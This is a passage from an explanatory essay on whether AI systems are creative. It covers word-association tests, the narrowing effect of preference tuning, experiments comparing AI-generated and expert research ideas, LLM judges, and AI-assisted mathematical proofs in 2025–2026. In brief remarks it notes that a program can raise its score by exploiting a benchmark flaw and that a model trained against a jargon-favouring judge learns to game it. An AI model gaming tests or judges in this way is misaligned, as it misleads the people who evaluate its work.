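The lists of unrelated words look much less creative when compared with each other. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, *microscope* appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists, and *ocean* appeared in over 90% of those from its successor, GPT-4-turbo. The most common word among people, *car*, appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Schapiro and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 models they tested, but it included *quasar* in 39 of its 40 lists.

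Training on human preferences is a likely cause. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and raters score one of them a point higher. If training did nothing but maximise the score, the model would end up always giving that answer, even if the other one is nearly as good. Developers therefore often add a penalty for straying from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and r(y) is the rating of answer y, the best balance between rating and penalty is

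new p(y) ∝ old p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.5, the preferred answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, a split of 88% to 12%. With β = 0.25, the split is 98% to 2%. So a small but consistent preference among raters can nearly eliminate an answer they thought was fine.

Schapiro and colleagues measured the narrowing by comparing five models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the average score for unrelated words from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97, out of a possible 400. The tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words and put *basket* in every list.

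This is good evidence that tuning narrows what models produce, but weaker evidence that human preferences cause the narrowing. Instruction tuning often includes training on example answers as well as on preferences, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The five models were also small, and the untuned versions got the task in a different form, as a text to complete.

Raising the temperature does not undo the narrowing. GPT-5.4 used 98 different words at T = 1 and 99 at T = 2. The formula for the probabilities suggests why. If *quasar* scores 10 points higher than the second-ranked word, it is about 22,000 times as likely at T = 1 and still 148 times as likely at T = 2. The higher setting may also have had no effect, since Nakajima and colleagues found that some families of models don't support high temperatures.

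Other remedies change the model itself. Schapiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers located the weights most important for divergent thinking and amplified them. This raised the model's scores for producing unrelated words, and also people's ratings of its creativity on longer tasks. Developers can also change which qualities preference training rewards. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) describe a version of Llama trained for novelty, surprise and diversity as well as quality. They found that its internal activity resembled the brain activity of people having highly creative ideas, but not of people having less creative ones. This is only indirect evidence that the model's ideas are better.

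A model can score high and still produce varied answers. Command R+, a tuned model from Cohere, ranked 14th of the 55 models with a score of 87.7, and it used over 350 different words in its 40 lists. Variety matters in research because someone who asks a model for 40 hypotheses gains little if they are nearly all the same.

### Whether the tests work on machines

Nakajima and colleagues drew nouns at random from a dictionary and scored them like any other list, using a newer kind of embedding that is less distorted by rare words. No family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding the noun that is least similar, on average, to those already in the list. Its lists averaged 94.1, well above those of both people and models.

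So a high score doesn't require creativity, but the test could still be useful for comparing language models, just as a vocabulary test can compare readers even though a dictionary contains every answer. Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on the word test with their scores on three creative-writing benchmarks and found correlations of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61. To check whether the test merely picks out models that are good at everything, they predicted each model's writing score from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects, and correlated the word test with the part of the writing score that the exam didn't predict. The correlations were still 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68.

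This supports the test better than one might expect, given that it can be passed with random words. But language models judge two of the three writing benchmarks, and chatbot users vote on the third, so a high writing score may reflect polish as much as originality.

The Remote Associates Test predicted writing quality less reliably. Each question has a single answer. For example, the word that goes with *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake* is *cheese*. Models that did well on the test also tended to write better, but the correlations were no longer significant once Schapiro and colleagues controlled for the exam results.

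None of the tests predicted how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats an open-ended request. Schapiro and colleagues call this *jagged creativity*, because a model can be excellent at giving one unusual answer and poor at giving different ones. Their statistics alone don't establish this, and the 39 lists containing *quasar* are more convincing evidence. The correlation between the word test and one of their two measures of variety was 0.30. With only 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

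Nakajima and colleagues tried to improve the word test by adding appropriateness, the other half of the standard definition of creativity. In their version, the ten words must be as different from each other as possible but still relate to a cue. For *unity*, the words Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave included *fragmentation*, *harmony* and *coalition*. A model passes if its words are on average closer to the cue than random nouns are, and its score is then the average distance between its words. Every model passed, but smaller models generally scored highest, while more advanced ones chose words closer to the cue and to each other.

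Nakajima and colleagues suggest that scale, instruction tuning and safety training make models more conservative, though they stress that they have not tested this. Another possible explanation is the scoring. A model's words only have to be closer to the cue than random nouns are, which is very easy to achieve, and after that only distance affects the score. A model whose words are barely relevant can therefore outscore one whose words are apt. In Schapiro and colleagues' data, scores on this version did not significantly predict scores on any of the seven creativity benchmarks, although the original test predicted several of them. How closely the words fit the cue did predict scores on two of the three writing benchmarks.

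Models may also have seen the tests in training. When Nakajima and colleagues told them to maximise their score on the Divergent Association Task, without explaining the task, most model families scored higher than they did with the normal instructions. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026) raises a similar concern about a comparison in which GPT-4 beat 151 people on three tests of divergent thinking. All three tests are older than today's language models, so the review treats GPT-4's lead as an upper bound until someone repeats the comparison with new material.

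### Whether more capable models are more creative

Schapiro and colleagues also report how each creativity benchmark correlates with the MMLU-Pro exam across models:

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|
| Creative writing, by users' votes | 0.87 |
| Creative writing, by an AI judge's comparisons | 0.77 |
| Stories with required elements, by AI judges' marks | 0.47 |
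| Combining unrelated concepts into new ones | 0.61 |
| Research ideas from a single keyword | 0.18 |
| Variety and quality of repeated answers | −0.32 |
| Variety of repeated answers | −0.59 |

More capable models write better stories and combine concepts better, which fits the link Beaty and colleagues found between creativity and general ability. But more capable models also repeat themselves more. The cause may be that companies put more preference training into their best models, rather than capability itself. If so, the negative correlations between capability and variety could disappear when developers change how they tune models.

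The correlation for research ideas is the most relevant to whether AI systems could invent better AI, and it is close to zero. But it is hard to interpret because the benchmark averages originality with qualities such as clarity and feasibility, AI judges score the ideas, and with so few models a correlation of 0.18 could easily be chance. In one case, QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small model, scored higher on originality than much larger models despite having less knowledge. Zhuo and colleagues also mention a study in which a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model slightly outperformed a 123-billion-parameter one at generating scientific ideas.

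Zhuo and colleagues studied the effect of size more systematically, collecting 700 lists of unrelated words from each of 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Within the same model family, a tenfold increase in size added 1.5 points on average, but the gains shrank as models grew. The same happened when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films. The results held at other sampling temperatures and without the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

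Their curve is a quadratic, which has to turn downwards eventually, so it can't show whether creativity would level off or decline in larger models. Size is also a poor measure of capability, since a small model with better training can outperform a larger, older one. The word test may explain some of the flattening too. Even a program designed to find the most distant words averages only about 94, so models that already score around 90 have almost no room to improve. To find out whether the flattening comes from the models or the test, researchers would need a task on which the best models still score far below the maximum.

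## How machines tell good new ideas from bad ones

Most new ideas are bad, so a creative person or machine also has to recognise the few good ones and keep them. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, much as evolution does. People try out many thoughts, compare them with some standard and remember the ones that meet it. By "blind" he meant that someone who goes beyond what is already known can't tell in advance which attempt will succeed, not that the attempts are random.

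A list of ten unrelated words tests variation but hardly tests evaluation, which is where some researchers think language models fall short.

### Sutton's argument

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk recorded in 2026, the computer scientist Richard Sutton starts from an old joke about a reviewer who calls a researcher's work both new and good, except that the good parts are not new and the new parts are not good. Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks this exactly describes generative AI, by which he means models that learn from examples to produce similar text, images or video. Their output is good when it follows the examples, because the examples were good, but any departure from them is random. Nothing in this kind of training lets the model evaluate its output as it produces it, so if it produces a good new idea, the idea "flickers away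 and is lost".

Sutton does not think that all AI has this problem. He says that AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold and the programming agent Claude Code have found things that are both new and good because they have a clear objective, as checkmate is in chess. A person can also do the evaluating, for example by choosing the best of several generated pictures, and Sutton counts the whole process as discovery. But he expects fully autonomous AI only where the system itself has an explicit goal.

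A generative model can produce something unfamiliar that still follows the patterns of good examples, so Sutton's claim that such models are never new and good at once is too strong. Even with ordinary next-token training, Nagarajan and colleagues' networks produced some new triples that obeyed the hidden rule, without checking anything. Sutton himself says that variation is always partly informed, since a good scientist doesn't pick theories at random. His stronger point is that a model that produces both valid and invalid triples still needs some way to tell them apart.

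The argument also applies to fewer systems than it might seem to. Reinforcement learning adds steps that evaluate outputs and retain what works during training, and an agent that tests its own code adds these steps at run time. Sutton accepts that such additions make some language models more than imitators. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* interprets his criticism as aimed at models that don't evaluate their own output at run time. It treats as an open question how far evaluation can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

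### When the machine can run the test

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players almost never played at that stage. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win.

One of AlphaGo's networks had learned from human games to estimate how likely an expert was to play each move. It gave move 37 a chance of about one in 10,000, so a program that only imitated experts would almost never have played it. A second network had learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, using millions of positions from games that AlphaGo played against itself, each labelled with the eventual winner. A search algorithm used both networks to explore how the game might continue, and selected move 37 because the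 continuations looked good.

Until a game was nearly over, AlphaGo had to rely largely on learned estimates of who would win, and these could be wrong. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated extremely unlikely. AlphaGo's estimates took several more moves to reflect that its position had collapsed, and it lost. So a system can find moves that experts had overlooked even if its learned estimates are sometimes wrong, at least if it has learned from millions of cases with known outcomes.

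AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve computer programs:

1. Software picks a parent program from a collection of promising ones.
2. A language model proposes a change to the parent's code.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The best programs join the collection and can become parents in turn.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, and it works for complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can confirm that AlphaEvolve's method is correct by multiplying out the algebra.

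People chose the problem, restated it in a known way as a search for numbers that satisfy certain equations, and wrote both a first version of the search program and the code that scored the results. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the search program until the program found a result better than 49. In Sutton's terms, the machine did the variation, evaluation and retention, but people defined what counted as better.

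### Rating research ideas on paper

Most research ideas can't be scored so quickly, because testing one takes weeks or months. Researchers often judge them from written proposals instead. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used this method to compare a language model's ideas with those of experts in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language.

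Forty-nine researchers each received $300 to write one idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the best five. Each idea had to propose a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy or safety. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, produced ideas on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, threw out near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

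The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The result therefore compares the ideas the agent ranked highest with fairly typical ideas from experts.

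The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers in half and checked whether the two halves agreed on which ideas ranked in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The same measure gives 66% and 71.9% for papers submitted to two AI conferences, where reviewers can see results. An average over a hundred reviews can still be informative, but one reviewer's score for a single proposal is a poor guide to what another reviewer would think.

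Si picked a third set of proposals himself from the same pool of machine ideas, and only 17 of his 49 choices matched the agent's. His selection scored 5.34 overall and was significantly better than the researchers' ideas on some of the tests, while the agent's selection was not. The agent had apparently produced better ideas than the ones it chose.

### Carrying the ideas out

The follow-up experiment tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea from the first experiment. People had written 19 of these ideas and the model had written 24. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then judged the papers and code blind.

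| Average score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the researchers' on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on all of them afterwards. The final ranking is uncertain because, with only 43 projects, none of the differences is statistically significant. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent. However, the scores of the model's ideas did fall significantly more than those of the researchers' ideas on all four measures.

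Poor workmanship is unlikely to explain the result. Reviewers rated both groups of projects almost equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. To save time and money, the researchers did change six of the model's proposals, replacing human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic ratings. The conclusions were the same without those six.

Luck may account for a little of the drop. The model's 24 ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the agent's ideas in the first experiment averaged about 5.5, so a new set of reviewers would probably have scored these 24 somewhat lower even if nobody had carried them out. But that explains roughly half a point of the 1.9-point drop.

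The reviewers' comments suggest a more important reason. When they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. When they read a paper, they could see that the method hadn't worked, or that it was expensive, or that nobody had compared it with an obvious alternative. One idea, called Empathetic Cascading Networks, turned out to be hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

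The way the agent chose its ideas may have made this worse. It put forward the most impressive of many proposals, while each researcher wrote only one. If the same qualities impressed the agent's ranker and human readers, the chosen proposals would look better than they were. Researchers have also seen many prompting tricks fail, which may have kept them from suggesting some of the attractive ones that don't work.

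Even so, the experts' first impressions were a poor guide. On most measures, an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, and for the excitement of the model's ideas the correlation was negative. People also struggle to evaluate ideas without trying them, so this weakness is not unique to machines.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models, four of them released in 2026, with that year's research papers. Blind reviewers rated the proposals 11 points out of 100 lower. Proposals that resembled no human paper were especially weak on execution, trailing by 15 points instead of 8. The study sets a higher standard than Si's experiments, because it compares the models with work that researchers thought worth turning into a paper, rather than with ideas written for $300. Still, the results suggest that newer models also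 have trouble combining unfamiliar ideas with sound plans.

### Language models as judges

If a model could judge ideas well, it could discard its own bad ones. In their first experiment, Si and colleagues tested several model-based judges on whether they could separate the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter. The best judge agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. Some judges did worse than chance. The same model that did best here distinguished accepted conference submissions from rejected ones 71.4% of the time, but its training data may have included some of those papers or their public reviews, and the papers described research that had already been carried out.

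In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested models on more ordinary ideas. They asked 293 people for solutions to two workplace problems and for ways to save water, and collected 1,103 ideas. Three trained raters and six models scored each idea for creativity. The models' scores correlated with the raters' average at between 0.41 and 0.52.

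These numbers look low, but human raters don't agree perfectly either. Any two of them would correlate at about 0.45, judging by the agreement that Lyu and colleagues report. From this we can work out how well a fourth person with the same training should match the average of the other three:

0.45 / √((1 + 2 × 0.45)/3) = 0.57

The best model was therefore only slightly worse than another trained person would have been. The models were also small or fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

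The average rating from all six models, though, matched the human raters no better than the best model did alone, with a correlation of 0.50. Averaging three people's ratings raises their reliability from 0.45 to 0.71, because their individual errors partly cancel. The models probably made many of the same mistakes, or at least disagreed with people in the same way.

Some of this disagreement may count in the models' favor. In another part of the study, 1,195 people and the same models judged products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Adding a sentence about, for example, a product's prestigious brand or how fashionable it was raised people's creativity ratings but barely changed the models'. Fashion shouldn't affect the choice between neural network designs either.

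The low weight the models gave feasibility is more worrying. When Lyu and colleagues asked what makes a product creative, the models put novelty first and rated feasibility at 3.35 out of 7, below the midpoint. A judge with those priorities would favour the kind of idea that did well on paper but badly in practice in Si's experiments. However, the question was about which products are creative, not which ideas are worth pursuing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing scientific papers focus on technical validity and attend less to novelty than experts do. So a model's standards seem to depend a good deal on what it has been asked.

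Research ideas are harder to judge than ways to save water. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 ratings by experts. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' ratings on any quality, and the models gave most ideas similar marks, a bit above the middle of the scale.

A simple calculation shows what a correlation of 0.35 costs. Suppose that the quality of ideas is normally distributed and that a judge's ratings correlate with quality at r. If the judge picks its favourite from n ideas, the average quality of that favourite, in standard deviations above the mean, is

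r · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. Si's agent had only about 200 different ideas per topic once the near-duplicates were gone, and m(200) is about 2.75. A perfect judge would therefore find an idea 2.75 standard deviations above average, while a judge with r = 0.35 would find one only 0.96 above. If all 4,000 of the agent's ideas had been different, m would have been about 3.6 and the second judge's choice would have improved by only 0.3. Raising r from 0.35 to 0.5 would help more than that, without a single extra idea.

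The true r is unknown. Experts' ratings are an unreliable measure of quality, so a model might track real quality better or worse than it tracks the experts' ratings.

Newer models still disagree about novelty. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched the literature to decide whether each of 415 proposed experiments was new. Claude called 387 of them distinct from existing work, while GPT called only 298 distinct. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because GPT was so much stricter, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.31. The figures imply that GPT also rejected roughly 25 of the 28 experiments that Claude considered close variants of earlier work, along with many others. The models differ mainly in how strictly they judge novelty, and their agreement doesn't show which of them, if either, applies the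 right standard.

### Where better evaluation could come from

Developers could train models to judge ideas better. AlphaGo's estimates were good because it had millions of finished games to learn from, and research has nothing comparable. The 43 projects in Si's second experiment took about 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, and produced only 43 examples to learn from. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results in published papers to predict which ideas will work. Published papers would provide far more examples, though too few of them would be failures.

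*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained to write proposals that anticipate later work. Graduate students compared its proposals with ones derived from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the human one in 25, with 10 ties. This is encouraging, but the judges were seldom unanimous and the comparison covered only proposals, a stage at which the model in Si's first experiment had also done well.

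Model judges can also supply the rewards in training, as in *Debate as Reward* (2026), which acknowledges that models have difficulty scoring scientific ideas. But if the judge overrates fashionable jargon, the model being trained will learn to use it, and its scores will rise without its ideas improving.

The more dependable remedy is to test the ideas, though how practical this is depends on the field. A computer can quickly check a formal proof or run a program's tests, and can do so thousands of times. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes automated research systems that run code, call scientific software, operate laboratory robots or hand steps over to people, and finds that running code is the most common of these methods in machine learning. Testing is slower in chemistry and biology, because even a very intelligent machine has to wait for reactions to finish and cells to grow. A drug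 may need years of trials. In painting or philosophy, no test can settle whether an idea is good without someone's judgment.

Machines can test new ideas more easily in AI research than in most fields, which matters for Good's argument. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) mentions recent systems that carry out their ideas automatically and use the results as feedback. But such tests are less conclusive than a win at Go. A training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and developers can't afford thousands of full-sized training runs. A program can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark.

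A test also doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, an investment firm's account of a talk by Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind, says that we can search for anything we can measure, but we don't yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good. AlphaEvolve's evaluator could establish that 48 multiplications are fewer than 49, but not that matrix multiplication was worth working on.

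So a lack of evaluation is not a permanent limit on machines, at least where they can run cheap, reliable experiments. Researchers could find out how much of the gap this lack explains by repeating both of Si's experiments with two versions of a current agent. One would submit its proposals immediately, and the other would first spend a few days running small trials and dropping the ideas that failed. If only the second agent's ideas held up when researchers carried them out, the main problem would be a lack of feedback, which developers know how to supply. If the second agent's ideas still fell far short of the researchers', it probably had too few good ideas to choose from.

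## Machine discoveries, and whether any changed the framework of a field

Machines can test their ideas most easily in mathematics, and most of the discoveries that companies have credited to AI since 2025 are proofs. A few more come from biology and physics. What these discoveries show about creativity depends on who chose the problem, how much of the method people had already worked out, and whether anyone independent has checked the result.

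### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, especially one that uses different terminology, but the ideas in it aren't the model's.

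A stronger case followed in January 2026. Problem 728 concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Two enthusiasts gave it to GPT-5.2 Pro, which produced an argument. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, then turned the argument into code for the proof assistant Lean, which confirmed that it was valid. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He added that nobody had found the result in the literature, although similar results with similar proofs existed. People chose the problem and had to work out what Erdős meant, because his wording allowed trivial answers.

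Later that month GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 281. Tao praised the proof, but a visitor to Bloom's site noticed that the answer also follows from two theorems published decades earlier. Lean cannot detect such overlaps because it checks only whether a proof is valid. Only people or programs that search the literature can establish that a result is historically creative.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

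∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν measures internal friction and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u · ∇)u can concentrate fast motion, while the friction term ν∆u smooths it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

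The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. As Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains, the prize rules accept any of four answers, two of which allow a smooth outside force. Most mathematicians ignore those two and study a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had proved that a blow-up can happen in a fluid acted on by an outside force. OpenAI had not singled out this problem. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then tested the model on all the open ones. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that they hadn't expected it to solve any, according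 to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

About 100 agents started with the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that they found a blow-up after roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then expanded the effort to some 10,000 agents, and the Navier–Stokes proof was ready 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

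The idea of using a force predates the agents' work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a gentle force of exactly the right shape can make a fluid break down. The agents extended this approach to the full equations, and they also proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with no force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that the result, if it holds up, was by a significant margin the most important proof an AI model had found so far.

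Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was acting in a personal capacity, had been pursuing the same approach and had spent about a year on related equations. They used Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, on 15 August they obtained blow-ups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids with buoyancy. They verified the work in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called their proof, which was also partly machine-made, the most horrendous he had seen.

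Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company never answered the question about training. OpenAI has since said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was released, and that it recognises their priority on Euler. But it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The two sides also disagree about credit. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that Buckmaster claims OpenAI offered him a solo paper without Alpöge's name, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denies asking for the name to be removed.

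Even if the model did learn from those drafts, the agents still had a great deal to work out, because the drafts did not contain a solution to Navier–Stokes. The drafts could have supplied the idea that a smooth force was worth trying, which is arguably the most original decision in the project, but the model could also have got that from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. An outside examiner with access to the training data might be able to tell where the idea came from. The agents' transcripts alone would not be enough, because a model does not record the sources of its ideas.

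In October Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, and his team found a mismatch between the Lean code and the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, the version most mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that nobody outside their team had reported checking it, and that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

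### The October manuscripts and Yang–Mills

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who puts the October release at 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. When a prompt states a conjecture, someone else has already chosen what to prove, and the model has to find the method.

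At a meeting at the Royal Society later that month, many mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing papers that people could hardly read. This makes the papers' originality hard to judge. A few hundred correct theorems could all come from applying known techniques with unusual persistence, and someone has to understand the proofs to find out whether any of them uses a brilliant new technique.

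OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in as little space as possible, from three dimensions to any number. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Researchers had long assumed this hypothesis was true and used it to argue that other problems are hard too. If the disproof is correct, they will have to reconsider those arguments, which is more disruptive than confirming an accepted belief.

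The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model proved the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI spent two weeks confirming that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They said they did not fully understand the model's 1,147-page explanation, which OpenAI had not published.

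The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme but found it very complicated, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. In Boden's terms, the model explored a space that Balaban had opened. Witten guesses that the second part is much further off, because there is no comparable earlier work to build on. This is in effect a prediction about machine creativity, since a model that proved the second part soon would have done so without such earlier work.

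### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum has a finite value when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of s. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency.

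Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, which starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree D that has a zero of order at least m at each solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/m solutions. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold zero at every solution allows at most 100 solutions.

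Proving that a zero is tenfold involves differentiating the polynomial repeatedly. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Alpöge uses a series of transformations instead. He says the series was his idea, but he credits Claude with determining how long it had to be and with other crucial steps. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and admits that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

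The proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, was checked unusually thoroughly. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it a day after the announcement. The Lean community also confirmed that the code proves the real Riemann hypothesis rather than a weaker statement with the same name. The Clay Institute will still wait, because its rules require publication, general acceptance and a two-year delay. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the mathematician Hector Pasten expects a correct and understood proof to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

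This proof is the best candidate for a change of framework. One reason is that Tao, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, had said in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof might still turn out to be a very long combination of existing tools. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which could be true in either case. If the new idea is the substitute for differentiation, then by Alpöge's account a person had it. Claude's contribution would be making that idea work, and nobody knows yet how original that contribution is.

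### An enzyme system that others had studied

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. The scientists asked it to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave it five examples. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes and picked out 20 promising systems.

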